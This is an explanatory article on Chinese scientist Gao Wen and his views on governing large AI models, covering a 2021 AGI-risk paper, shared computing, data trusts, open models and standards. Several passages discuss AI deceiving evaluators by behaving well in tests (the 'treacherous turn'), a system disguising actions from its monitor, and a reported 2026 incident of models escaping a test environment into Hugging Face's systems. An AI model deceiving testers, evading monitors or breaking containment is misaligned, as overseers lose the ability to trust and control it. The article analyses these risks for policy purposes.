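# Gao Wen on governing and regulating large AI models in China

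## Who Gao Wen is and where his views are recorded

Gao Wen (高文, born in Dalian in 1956) is a Chinese computer scientist known for his work on video compression. Since 2018 he has directed Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institution in Shenzhen that builds AI supercomputers and trains large AI models. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government on technology. He has occasionally spoken, or put his name to a paper, about the dangers of advanced AI and what the state and its laboratories should do. These remarks are mostly in Chinese and are scattered across forum talks, news reports and an engineering journal.

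### Career and offices

Gao earned a doctorate at Harbin Institute of Technology in 1988 and a second, in electronics, at the University of Tokyo in 1991. In 2002 he set up the AVS working group, which writes China's own video-coding standards, and in 2006 he joined Peking University. From 2013 to 2018 he was a vice-president of the National Natural Science Foundation, the main state funder of basic research, and from 2016 to 2020 he was president of the China Computer Federation, the country's professional society for computing.

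He is also a deputy to the 14th National People's Congress, China's parliament, whose five-year term began in March 2023, according to the Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Gao Wen* (2023), an official speaker biography. The biography uses the past tense ("was a deputy"), apparently by mistake, because EyeShenzhen's *Innovation, private economy, GBA, well-being top concerns of SZ deputies* (2025) names him among the deputies at that congress's third session in March 2025. Neither source mentions a seat in an earlier congress. The biography also lists him as leader of the AVS group and chair of AITISA, an alliance of companies and research institutes that works on AI standards and open-source software.

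None of these posts makes him a regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads on the rules for public AI services. His seat in a congress of nearly three thousand deputies gives him a yearly opportunity to present his views, but little voting power. He has standing because he runs a large public laboratory, he has helped distribute research money, and officials ask him for advice.

### The Politburo lecture of 31 October 2018

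Gao's best-known briefing to China's leaders was on the afternoon of 31 October 2018, when he lectured at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. Xinhua, the state news agency, named him in its report that day, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in English.

Xinhua covered Gao in one sentence, reporting that the Peking University professor and academician "explained the issue and discussed his opinions and suggestions." The members listened and held a discussion. Nearly all the rest of the long report is Xi Jinping's speech.

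DigiChina's editors quote the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote in 2007 that the Politburo invites top experts to these sessions to lecture on their specialities. Lu added that leaders also use the sessions to send signals to lower officials, build consensus among themselves, advance policies and improve their image. If Lu is right, Gao's invitation shows that the leadership considered him a leading expert and AI important enough for a session. Politburo sessions on AI are rare, and CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, dates the next one to April 2025.

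It is unclear whether Gao changed anyone's mind. The government had issued its national AI plan in July 2017, fifteen months before the session, and he already sat on the advisory committee it formed in 2018 to help carry out the plan. He may have had influence through that committee, or while officials were preparing the session. Xi's speech called for "analysis and prevention of potential risks" and for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable", but Xinhua's report does not link these calls to Gao.

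Tan Tieniu, another computer-vision professor, lectured the standing committee of the National People's Congress on AI in the same year. His text is public as Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, and can be compared line by line with later Chinese policy. Gao's lecture, by contrast, is recorded only in Xinhua's sentence, and later official accounts omit even that. CCTV's *向新而行* (2025) recalls the session through Xi's image of AI as the "lead goose" (头雁) that draws the flock behind it, and doesn't mention Gao. In March 2025 the science news site ScienceNet ran an item on Gao's work as a deputy under a headline in which he urged China to make good use of the lead-goose effect, so by then, at least, he was borrowing Xi's image.

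### Large models, anquan, and development with security

A large model (大模型) is an AI model with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from broad data, and users can then adapt it to many tasks. Chinese writers disagree about where the category ends, though most include models that handle images or several media as well as language models. In *Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain*, Gao (2020) presented an early example built by his laboratory, Peng Cheng Pangu, a Chinese-language model with 200 billion parameters. His team had filtered 80 terabytes of raw data down to about 1.1 terabytes for it. According to his slides, the team also compared a smaller Pangu, with 2.6 billion parameters, against a Chinese rival of the same size on sixteen language tasks. Pangu did better on eleven tasks with no worked examples,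 twelve with one and thirteen with a few. A 13-billion-parameter version could translate after training on text in five languages. Because large models can be adapted to so many tasks, nobody can list all their uses in advance, which makes them awkward to regulate.

Anquan (安全) is harder to translate. English distinguishes safety, meaning protection from accidents, from security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. Chinese has one everyday word for both, which also forms part of the terms for national security, cybersecurity and data security. Gao co-wrote *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single system able to handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour. The paper translates the anquan in its title as "security", although much of its subject, such as models whose workings nobody can interpret,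 is what English-speaking researchers call AI safety. Its introduction uses the same Chinese word for the topic of an American paper titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Observers of Chinese policy disagree over how much to read into the word *anquan*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the loose official term has started to take in international concerns, including existential risk. China Media Project reports his view in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) but is wary of it. Its example of "imagined convergence" between China and the West is a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The word alone is therefore weak evidence of what Gao means. In his slides it mostly concerns private data that might leak or be stolen, while in the 2021 paper it extends to machines that people can no longer control. Reading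 the paper's broader meaning into the slides would make him seem far more worried about AI than he does there.

Chinese officials say that they give equal weight to development and anquan (发展和安全并重), a formula that also appears in the 2023 Interim Measures, China's binding rules for public generative AI services. They mean something closer to mutual dependence than to the trade-off an English reader might infer. Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022), the text of a joint Party and government opinion on ethics in science, calls for a "benign interaction" (良性互动) between high-quality development and high-level security. Part of the reasoning is that unsafe technology does not last. In CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), researchers at a government-affiliated telecommunications institute wrote that the AI industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside its "development flywheel".

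The formula also implies, though this is easier to miss from outside, that a country that falls behind in AI is insecure. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that China must keep core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Gong Ke, a scientist rather than an official, puts it more bluntly. The headline of Caixin's interview with him, *对话龚克* (2026), calls not developing AI the greatest insecurity of all, and in the interview Gong warns against standing still in pursuit of absolute safety. The formula doesn't specify what should give way when a safeguard slows development. We therefore learn little from a Chinese scientist's endorsement of it, and more from which half he spends his time on.

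### The sources from 2018 to 2026

These are the main places to look for Gao's views:

- 31 October 2018: the Politburo lecture. This was his own speech, but Xinhua reported none of its content.
- 2021: the paper on AGI risk by Liu and colleagues, in the journal 中国工程科学. It is a co-authored paper, with Gao as the last of seven authors.
- Mid-2021 or later: the slides in which Gao described his laboratory's work for AI for Good, a programme of the United Nations' telecommunications agency. This was his own talk. The agency files the slides under December 2020, but they include test results from June 2021.
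- November 2023: two ScienceNet items. The headline of one has Gao saying that ethics review safeguards the use of technology for good, and the other is about how AI changes us. Both present his own views, in the form of news.
- March 2025: his proposals as a deputy. EyeShenzhen reported that he would file a motion on national AI datasets and on "AI pioneer cities", and ScienceNet ran its lead-goose item. These are his own positions, again by way of reporters.
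- 13 September 2026: a keynote by video link to the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai, on how China should organise research. It was his own speech, which survives in a summary by two China News Service reporters, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *高文院士：中国科研体系应“四路并进”*. ScienceNet reprinted their report with links to its items of 2023 and 2025.

Peng Cheng Laboratory issued none of these in its own name. The slides come closest, since they open with the heading "What we are doing", where "we" means the laboratory.

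Gao's own talks are the best evidence of what he wants, and the slides are the most direct part of that evidence because they are in his own words. They still need to be read in Chinese, because the English on them is rough. For example, the English text is that models "should" be open-source, but the Chinese word beside it is 必须, "must". The "network shooting range" on one slide means a cyber range, a closed environment for running untrusted code. The slides also give his conclusions with very little of the reasoning.

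The 2026 keynote is the most recent item and should count most in judging his current views. But Sun and Zheng paraphrase him throughout, and reporters choose what to keep. Their summary doesn't mention AI risk or regulation, but this is only weak evidence that he has lost interest in either, because the session was about using AI in scientific research. The 2025 motion is better evidence of his priorities because a deputy picks his own subject, although EyeShenzhen described a plan, not its outcome.

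The 2021 paper discusses risk in the most depth, but its views are the hardest to attribute to Gao. He is listed last, the place that usually goes to the senior researcher in Chinese computer science. By signing the paper he took responsibility for all of it, but he did not necessarily write any particular sentence. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University colleague who also sat on the government's AI advisory committee, is listed just before him. The paper cites four works by Huang on brain-like machines and AGI and none by Gao. My guess, based only on the reference list, is that Huang and the younger authors supplied most of the thinking about AGI and that Gao agreed with it.

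*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay that collects such warnings, considers it unlikely that they are meant for foreigners, as readers outside China sometimes suspect, because most appeared in Chinese on local platforms and many were speeches to wholly Chinese audiences. This argument fits the 2021 paper better than the slides, which Gao prepared in two languages for a United Nations programme. But a domestic audience also brings pressures. The Chinese Academy of Engineering paid for the paper through a consulting project on AI anquan and technological self-reliance, so its seven authors were writing for people who had already decided that both subjects mattered.

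The laboratory's actions also offer evidence of Gao's views. Its public release of Pangu's code, model and training text is solid evidence of a policy he was willing to direct, but weaker evidence of what he would ask of private companies. In the same slides, he describes the laboratory's supercomputer as serving national strategy and Shenzhen's local needs, and a director with those obligations does not choose every policy himself.

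## The risks of advanced AI and the safeguards he co-proposed

Gao is the last author of one long discussion of AI risk, a paper by Liu and colleagues with the English title *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021). The journal received the manuscript on 7 April 2021 and published it online on 1 June, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper lists Peking University's computer science department as the affiliation, so it is not a statement of Peng Cheng Laboratory's policy.

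The paper is about AGI, which did not exist, rather than the regulation of chatbots, so applying it to current models is a stretch. It doesn't mention language models, although Gao's laboratory was building one that year. Liu and colleagues expected AGI to run on a "brain-like machine" (类脑机), a computer that copies the structure of the brain and passes signals as spikes. They thought scientists might map brains in enough detail for this within twenty years, and that better algorithms for existing narrow AI would never produce AGI by themselves.

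Chinese scientists disagreed at the time about whether to pursue AGI. Zhang Bo thought real AI was still far off, and Xu Zongben expected decades of work on what were basically mathematical problems. Zhou Zhihua advised against actively pursuing AGI, and Huang Tiejun, a co-author of the paper, had replied that humanity could not stop at narrow AI. Gao and his co-authors list these positions without choosing between them, and conclude only that researchers and programmers need safeguards and a code of conduct.

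### Three sources of risk

Liu and colleagues begin with models that nobody can explain. Their example is a medical system running on a brain-like machine. Doctors could measure how often it was right, but they would not know which facts about a patient had led to a diagnosis, or whether noise in the signal had changed it. If people can't see how a system reaches its output, they can't confirm that it still serves the purpose they gave it.

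On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the Cyberspace Administration, raised the same worry, putting poor interpretability in the first of five groups of AI risks, according to 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a state television report. Wang's reasons were that engineers struggle to locate faults and nobody can properly check whether a decision was reasonable.

Unreliable algorithms and hardware are a more ordinary problem. An AGI would have the same faults as other software, and more would depend on it. The authors cite a European rocket that failed because a number was too long for the hardware, and the Wall Street "flash crash", in which a false assumption led to wildly wrong share prices and, by their figure, losses of over a trillion dollars. They also expect hackers to attack AGI once it is widely used.

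The paper's third heading, uncontrollable consciousness, combines two separate arguments. The first is that AI could improve itself recursively. People would build and control the first system, but it would then design the rules for its own development more efficiently than people could, and end up far beyond human understanding. The second is that a conscious AGI could share what it learns, gradually take over human activities and make it legally unclear whether it is a person or property. The argument about self-improvement doesn't depend on the one about consciousness, because a program that designs its own successors is hard to control whether or not it is aware of anything.

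### Capability, motivation and behaviour

The abstract describes a "risk assessment system" with three dimensions. For capability, the authors use an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human skills form a landscape. Height stands for how hard a task is for a computer, and a rising sea covers what computers can already do. The critical point comes when the sea reaches the design of intelligence. After that, computers replace people in AI research, and nobody can guarantee that the algorithms these computers write will always be reliable.

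The authors begin their discussion of motivation with human choices, such as how to avoid an arms race in AI weapons and how to stop AI from widening inequality. They then turn to the machine's own motives. They see no need to worry while an AI is weak and people can control it. But they say that once it surpasses people and has human-like consciousness, it may stop obeying, and nobody could tell in advance. They call this the "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

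A regulator would not call this an assessment. The paper proposes no scale, measurement or score for any of the three dimensions, so a laboratory could not use it to find out how close its system was to the critical point. The section on behaviour also questions whether the obvious measurement would work.

### What a passed test can prove

The argument about behaviour takes up one paragraph, and it matters more for regulation than anything else in the paper. It has four steps:

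1. People are the principal, who hands over a task, and the AGI is the agent, who carries it out.
2. Unlike a human agent, the AGI can use its own analysis and knowledge to form different strategies for different situations.
3. Its behaviour in tests early in development therefore can't support a reasonable inference about its later reliability.
4. So methods that judge a system by its outward behaviour may fail.

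The second step needs more support than the paper gives it, since human employees also behave better on probation. The intended difference seems to be the size of the gap in understanding. An employer roughly understands what an employee could do, whereas people may not understand an AGI's options at all. In his book, Bostrom also treats control as a principal-agent problem and supplies the missing argument that a system with bad aims has a reason to behave well during testing, because good behaviour gets it released.

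The paper contains no mathematics, but Bayes' rule makes the point exact. When a system passes a test, the odds that it is reliable are multiplied by the chance that a reliable system passes, divided by the chance that an unreliable one does. Suppose a reliable system passes 99 times in 100, and an unreliable one that can't recognise the test passes 10 times in 100. A pass then improves the odds about tenfold. If the unreliable system can recognise the test and behaves well in it, it also passes 99 times in 100, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged, however many tests of the same kind are run.

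For a regulator, this is mainly an argument against relying on a single approval before release. A failed test is still informative, because it shows that the system can misbehave. Tests of a system's abilities are also somewhat more reliable than tests of how it chooses to behave, though a strategic system might hide its abilities too. A regulator who accepted the argument would want repeated testing after release and some way of examining the model's internal workings. Liu and colleagues draw none of these conclusions, and their argument applies less to China's current chatbot tests, which mostly check the content a model produces.

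In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) reported the admission that July in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*. The models misbehaved during the test, so the incident doesn't quite match the case Gao and his co-authors expected, in which a model passes and turns harmful later. It does undercut the assurance that nobody need worry until AI surpasses people in every respect, since neither model had done so. Because the damage came from the evaluation itself, testers need secure containment before they can usefully debate the standard for passing.

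### Rules, monitoring and standards

The authors divide their safeguards between the research stage and the application stage. The first is interpretability, which they want researchers to pursue through neuroscience, mathematics and meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. The meta-learning proposal is odd because they hope it will not only make models easier to interpret but also help AGI to "produce autonomous consciousness" as humans do, which they have just listed as a source of risk.

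Explicit rules on actions are a more concrete safeguard. Gao and his co-authors describe an AGI with a values network, which guides its reasoning, and an action network, which carries out actions. They doubt that anyone can constrain the values network, because its algorithm is too complex and its data too hard to control. They therefore propose writing rules into the action network and checking each action against them. However, a series of permitted actions can add up to a harmful one.

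Monitoring partly answers that problem. Gao and his co-authors would adapt trusted computing, a defence against malicious code that they compare to an immune system. A monitor would track the AGI's behaviour over time and interrupt the AGI from outside if its behaviour didn't fit the right values. They write that this would ensure the AGI never acted against those values, which is far too confident. The monitor also relies on judging outward behaviour, a method they have just said may fail. It has one advantage over an early test, which is that it only has to recognise a bad action as it happens, not predict one years ahead. But a system much cleverer than its monitor could disguise the action, and the authors don't say who would operate the off switch.

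Their standardization scheme has four parts, and most of it is engineering:

- **Model design.** Common building blocks, interfaces and description languages would let developers move models between systems and run them faster on specialised chips.
- **Training methods.** A shared framework would make results easier to reproduce and let hardware speed up training.
- **Datasets.** Each industry would publish agreed data for training and testing, which the authors expect to improve both data security and quality.
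- **Security guarantees.** Clear, workable standards would cover the design, training and operation of AGI, and could expand as its uses became more complex.

The first two would mainly make AI cheaper and quicker to build. They have some safety value, because an outside examiner can check a model more easily if its training is reproducible, but the authors justify them largely by speed and convenience. Shared datasets could support common safety tests, although the authors don't say what those tests should contain. Only the security standards are fully a safety measure. The authors call them the strongest assurance against the risks but set no requirement that a developer could pass or fail. Standardization is also the part of the paper closest to Gao's own career in video coding.

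### Motives, values and cooperation

For AI in use, Gao and his co-authors discuss risks and safeguards that apply to ordinary AI, starting with harm that people cause. They recommend better detection of faked video, backed by legislation and training for journalists. They want safety to come first in self-driving cars, remote medicine and manufacturing, and they cite aircraft accidents in which pilots could not regain control from a faulty autopilot. They also warn about malicious third-party components.

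Gao and his co-authors are most sceptical about motivation selection, which is meant for superintelligence. They take four approaches from Bostrom. *Direct specification* means writing down rules or goals. They object that Isaac Asimov's law against harming humans leaves "harm" and "human" undefined, and that nobody is likely to get a detailed rulebook right the first time. Goals have the same problem, since an AI told to keep people smiling could make them happy or could stimulate their facial muscles. *Domesticity* means giving the system modest ambitions so that it keeps its activity within set limits. *Augmentation* means making an agent with good motives more intelligent, but they doubt that the motives would survive the change. *Indirect normativity*, which they describe without assessing, means specifying a procedure by which the AI works out its own standards.

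They then consider loading human values into the AGI, because no list could cover every situation and people can't monitor a machine's motives all the time. This could be done with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates rules at random and keeps those that score well, or with reinforcement learning, in which a system picks up values as it learns to maximise reward. Both need a scoring method that already reflects human values, and producing one is most of the problem. Their own objection is that human values came out of a long evolution and fit the human brain. They think copying that process would work only with a simulation of a whole brain, which would require extraordinary microscopes and supercomputers, so by their account value loading isn't yet possible.

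Liu and colleagues want countries to cooperate by sharing AGI research, and they suggest that China learn from a declaration on AI cooperation that 25 European countries signed in 2018. But sharing research spreads capabilities as well as safeguards, and they don't explain how rivals would check one another's promises. They also call for training more specialists, especially at home, including entrepreneurs with a talent for commercial promotion. Training these people would help a country build AGI at least as much as it would help control it.

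### "The default result"

In the sentence that foreign readers quote most, the authors warn in the conclusion that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic", in the translation used by Sheehan (2024) in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. By "default" they mean what happens if nobody takes effective countermeasures. They don't ask anyone to stop building AGI, but they want humanity to design a controlled intelligence explosion, with starting conditions that keep the outcome within acceptable limits.

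The paper offers little support for the word "inevitably". Bostrom titled one of his chapters "Is the default outcome doom?" and needed a long argument about machine motives to support his answer. Liu and colleagues cite his book five times, for the treacherous turn, superintelligence, the four approaches to motivation, domesticity and the obstacles to brain simulation, but they leave out most of the reasoning that connects intelligence with disaster. Sheehan calls the arguments "not especially novel" and thinks the paper is notable because of Gao's standing in Chinese technical and political circles. That seems right, since the paper is good evidence that Bostrom's ideas had reached senior Chinese scientists by 2021 but gives little sign that they had tested them.

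Consciousness is the weakest part of the borrowed material. Fang Binxing, another member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told the annual conference of the Chinese Information Processing Society of China in November 2026 that there was no evidence of self-awareness in AI and that AI could threaten people without it.

 

In Guangming Net's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), Fang argues that an agent that can plan for itself will treat rules and human intervention as obstacles, and try to get round them, once it gives its goal more weight than its constraints. Fang puts much of the blame on reinforcement learning because it rewards results, whereas Liu and colleagues had suggested using it to instil values. Fang's own limits on AI are also more specific than theirs. For example, an AI may improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, and may use tools but not widen its own permissions.

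Even limits like these need someone to enforce them, and the 2021 paper doesn't say who would, which is a serious gap for a paper written under an advisory project. It proposes no threshold at which a developer must stop, no inspection powers for any agency, and no penalty for ignoring a standard.

Gao and his co-authors wrote that Chinese universities and companies concentrated on developing AI and paid little attention to AGI security. That criticism has dated because the subject now receives more attention. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces how the concerns of a few scientists in the late 2010s led to a national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Attention is still uneven, however. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that people could lose control of AGI but ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority because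 it is unlikely to happen soon. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), the investor Zhang Hongjiang calls worldwide spending on AI security far from adequate.

### How much of this is Gao's

The order of authors doesn't show how much Gao contributed to the paper, but by July 2024, at least, he was willing to present its framework as his own. On 5 July he spoke at a forum on AI safety in Shanghai. According to a summary by Concordia AI (2024), the forum's host, he divided AGI risks into technical problems within the systems, dangers from technological progress, and ethical concerns about both use and misuse. He proposed four of the paper's safeguards, in the same order: interpretability, control of value orientations, technical standards and international collaboration.

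Concordia AI's summary of the speech mentions neither an intelligence explosion nor a catastrophe, and Sheehan reports that Gao described AGI as a distant possibility at the same conference. Someone can consistently believe that AGI would be catastrophic by default and that it is a long way off, but the second belief makes the danger much less urgent. Sheehan also mentions later lectures by Gao on the subject but does not quote them.

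In May 2025 Gao told a forum on Chinese culture that cultural values should serve as a compass for AI and help it become a partner in human progress (Li, 2025, *Cultural values build heart of AI*). This was milder than the earlier idea of loading values into a machine so that it doesn't turn on its makers. It is fairest to say that Gao endorsed the whole paper in 2021 and repeated its safeguards alone in 2024, while its starkest sentence remains one he signed with six other people.

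## National laboratories, shared computing and standards

Gao wants the state to supply what most universities and companies can't afford alone, and he runs Peng Cheng Laboratory on that principle. It builds computers, arranges access to data and releases models, and others build on them. His slides for AI for Good list three requirements: enough computing power to train large models, plenty of data with protection for it, and open-source models.

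Gao leaves the economic argument for shared computing mostly implicit. A university might need thousands of chips for a few weeks and then none for months, so one shared machine wastes less money than many private ones. Sharing data is harder because the hospitals, banks, police forces and transport agencies that hold the most useful records usually can't hand them over.

### Training on data without taking it

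Gao's solution is a scheme called the Data Programming Interface, with the slogan "data does not move, model moves". The slides describe roughly this sequence:

1. The owner classifies its data by sensitivity and places it, in raw form, on a trusted computing platform.
2. The platform generates simulated samples without the private details. It passes them out through a gatekeeper, which controls what crosses between the protected area and the outside.
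3. A company or research team writes and debugs its program on the samples, and decides whether the full data would be worth using.
4. The team sends the program into a sealed area, the "model processing plant", where it trains on the full data. Nobody from the team may enter or look at the records.
5. The team declares which results it wants to take away. After a review, a filter lets out only general information, such as the model's parameters.

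In an extended version, the owner decides remotely who may use the data and can sell the right to use it without selling the data itself. Gao wanted several cities' data bureaus to place government records in such a "data trust" on the Cloud Brain.

The slogan is slightly misleading, since the data does move once, onto the platform. In federated learning, a common alternative, each owner keeps its records on its own machines and sends out only updates to a shared model. Gao's design is simpler for the programmer, but every owner has to trust the platform's operator, and keeping all the data in one place makes it a very attractive target for thieves.

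The last step is the weakest. Gao himself warns that data might leave hidden in the results, and a large model's parameters are much harder to check than an average or a table of totals. At two bytes each, Pangu's 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, more than a third of the size of its filtered training text, and no reviewer can read through them to see what the model has memorised. In 2020 researchers got GPT-2, a far smaller model, to reproduce passages of its training text, including people's names and phone numbers.

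Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. The trainer adds random noise so that including or removing any one person's record hardly changes the result. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes S, P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S], where M is the training procedure and a smaller ε means more privacy. The noise makes the model less accurate, and in his slides Gao relies on filtering and review instead. His scheme should therefore stop a company from copying a hospital's files, but it gives much less assurance when a large model has memorized some of them.

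### The Cloud Brain and the computing network

Cloud Brain II, the machine Gao described to the United Nations audience, has 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910 processors. Each is rated at 256 trillion operations a second at half precision, a less exact number format that suits AI training. Together they are rated at just over a billion billion operations a second. The slides also report times from MLPerf, a benchmark for training speed. On an image task, Cloud Brain II took 0.65 minutes with 1,024 chips, while the same number of Nvidia A100s took 0.58 minutes. Gao ranked Cloud Brain II first on a language task, which it completed in 2.69 minutes with 256 chips, compared with 3.36 minutes for Nvidia, but the Nvidia time came from an earlier round of the benchmark.

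The series has grown quickly. Its computing power is usually given in P, a million billion operations a second. The first machine had 100P in 2018, the second reached 1,000P in 2020, and the third will have 16,000P when complete, according to *首次斩获两个一等奖！广东牵头14项成果获国家科学技术奖* (2026), a report in the provincial newspaper 南方日报. If the newspaper counts operations as Gao did, 16,000P would equal about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022. The American company xAI had 100,000 of those in one cluster by late 2024. Cloud Brain III also ranked first on the IO500 list in June 2026, but IO500 measures how fast a system stores and retrieves data, not how fast it trains a model.

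Cloud Brain II gives 70 per cent of its running time to outside users and has supported the training of nearly a thousand Chinese models, according to 南方日报. *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓* (丰, 黎 and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at over a thousand and describes the users as universities and technology companies across the country. Neither report gives the models' sizes.

The machine is also the hub of the China Computing Network, which by July 2026 connected more than 40 clusters in over 20 cities. The network is meant to let a user in one city run a job on a computer in another, much as a household uses electricity without choosing the power station. In a signed *People's Daily* essay of February 2025, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, Gao likewise classed computing with electricity and water, and called for a single national market for computing. The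 Interim Measures also encourage shared computing. But computing is less interchangeable than electricity, because the clusters use different chips and programmers often have to adapt a model written for one before it runs well on another.

In March 2026 Gao told fellow deputies that the state should guide the building of the network's large centres, which would train models on cheap electricity, while the market placed smaller ones wherever users needed quick responses. Economic Daily's *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026) also reports his argument that China should support domestic technology but keep using mature foreign technology in which it has already invested. His position is more relaxed than one might expect, since his laboratory is on the US entity list, which restricts what American suppliers can sell it.

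One could object that the state is building all this while private companies produce the best Chinese models. In August 2026 Guangming Daily's *北京自研大模型网络安全能力升级* praised Kimi K3, then the largest open-source model, and new systems from Zhipu, Xiaomi and ByteDance, but credited none of them to a national laboratory. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that made it famous, on Nvidia chips.

Gao's laboratory arguably matters more as a supplier than as a competitor. In July 2026 its Cloud Brain project won a first-class national prize for scientific and technological progress, which the laboratory shared with Huawei, several universities, the speech-technology company iFlytek and the three state telecommunications operators. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026) credits the project with leading the construction of 25 computing centres, helping to sell over a million domestic chips and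 supporting more than half of China's large models. The last figure covers the whole project, including Huawei's chips and software, so the share of models trained on Gao's machine may be much smaller. Still, it suggests that the project made Huawei's chips a workable alternative when American ones became hard to buy.

China's leaders have settled on much the same division of roles. At the Politburo's AI session in April 2025, Xi called for a company-led innovation system, with coordinated computing infrastructure and more open data sharing, according to the official report. Gao's essay also gives leading companies the central role in innovation. This makes safety testing harder to enforce. A public laboratory could require safety testing of anyone who uses its computers, but a company with its own chips could ignore that requirement, and the companies with the strongest models are the most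 likely to have their own chips.

### Open models

In his slides, Gao compared how "open" Pangu and two other models were by whether outsiders could get the training data, the algorithm, the model and a working service. Pangu offered all four, while OpenAI's GPT-3 offered only the service and CPM, a smaller Chinese rival, offered only the model. The laboratory put its work on two public sites: iHub, a large "market place" for code, and OpenI, a more selective "boutique store".

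The terms for its successor are less clear. A Hong Kong Polytechnic University poster for a talk Gao gave in 2024 describes Mind, another series with a 200-billion-parameter model, as open-source, safe and fully under Chinese control. The laboratory invited outside partners to work on Mind and join an open-source consortium, a vaguer offer than publishing everything. The poster also says that Mind's output conforms to "Chinese core values", though a model can meet that standard and still help a user break into a computer.

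Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, or trained parameters, it can't repair or withdraw the copies on other people's machines, and users can retrain those copies to remove their safeguards. This hardly matters for Pangu, which is weak by current standards. It matters much more for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, because a model that can find security flaws to fix them can also help someone exploit them, and Guangming Daily reports that GLM-5.3 equals or beats leading closed foreign models on some cybersecurity tasks.

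Zhipu responded with a programme called "open-source shield" (开源的盾), which audits important open-source software without charge and gives its maintainers free use of the model. The best reply is partly that defenders get the tool too, and partly that outsiders can examine an open model properly. Gao argues in his essay that open source improves transparency and interpretability, and the interpretability research that he and his co-authors wanted in 2021 requires access to a model's internal workings. The case for examination seems strong, but the case about misuse depends on defenders acting faster than attackers, and many maintainers of open-source software are unpaid volunteers. It would make sense to require more testing before an open release than before a company offers a model through its own website, where it can still switch the model off, but neither the slides nor the essay contains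 such a rule.

Official support for openness grew after DeepSeek's success. On 4 March 2025 Lou Qinjian, spokesman for the National People's Congress session, said the company's breakthroughs showed that an open and sharing approach was the right choice, according to China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025). Gao has become less absolute. He wrote in the slides that models "must" be open-source, but in March 2026 he told Economic Daily that open and closed models could coexist and complement each other. By then he was talking about the whole industry, so he may still think that a public laboratory should publish its work.

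### AVS and what it can teach AI

Gao knows from experience how a Chinese technical standard succeeds. Around 2000 he led China's delegation to MPEG, the international group that writes video-coding standards. Chinese factories were then making huge numbers of DVD players and owed foreign patent holders a fee on each one. In 2002 he set up a working group to produce a Chinese alternative, AVS.

Companies and universities in the group proposed compression techniques, tested them in shared reference software and kept those that saved enough data to justify the extra computation. Members had to state in advance how they would license any patents involved. The resulting patent pool charged one yuan per device, compared with $2.50 for MPEG-2, the older standard used in DVDs. In 2006 the government made AVS a recommended national standard, so manufacturers were not required to use it.

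AVS was slow to spread because H.264, a strong international rival, had been ready since 2003. AVS progressed over twenty years, partly through good engineering and partly because the state acted as regulator and customer. The broadcasting authority adopted an improved version in 2012, and in 2014 it and the industry ministry issued a plan to move television channels and receivers to that version. State television used the third generation, AVS3, for its 8K broadcasts of the 2022 Winter Olympics, and the European digital television body DVB accepted AVS3 that year.

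Some of this also applies to AI. AITISA, the alliance that Gao chairs, has a similar structure. His slides show committees of technical experts working alongside groups of companies from fields such as medicine and transport. A standards group turns the companies' needs into specifications, and an open-source group turns them into working software. State buyers could then create demand, as they did for AVS. The method suits data formats, interfaces between chips and software, and records of how a developer trained a model. Most of the AGI standards that Gao and his co-authors proposed in 2021 are of this kind.

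Testing safety is different from testing a video decoder, because a video standard such as AVS specifies exactly what picture the decoder must produce from a given stream of bits. A manufacturer's decoder conforms if its output matches the reference decoder's for every valid stream. Testers can't try every stream, but they can choose a set that exercises each feature and check for wrong pixels. They can measure compression just as clearly by comparing how many bits two methods need for the same picture quality.

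Safety testing has no equivalent of the reference decoder used to check video decoders. Testers have to decide what counts as a harmless answer, which may depend on who is asking and why. Unlike a decoder receiving a television signal, a model also has to withstand malicious users looking for inputs that will make it fail. The developer or a customer may retrain the model after the test, whereas a decoder chip doesn't change. A Chinese evaluation of 38 models, described in Guangming Net's *安全与普惠如何平衡？* (2026), concluded that the rate at which models refuse dangerous requests doesn't measure their safety. Some models refused a blunt request but answered it when it was disguised, and models also refused legitimate questions. A standard could still require developers to run specified tests and publish the results, but passing those tests wouldn't establish that a model is safe.

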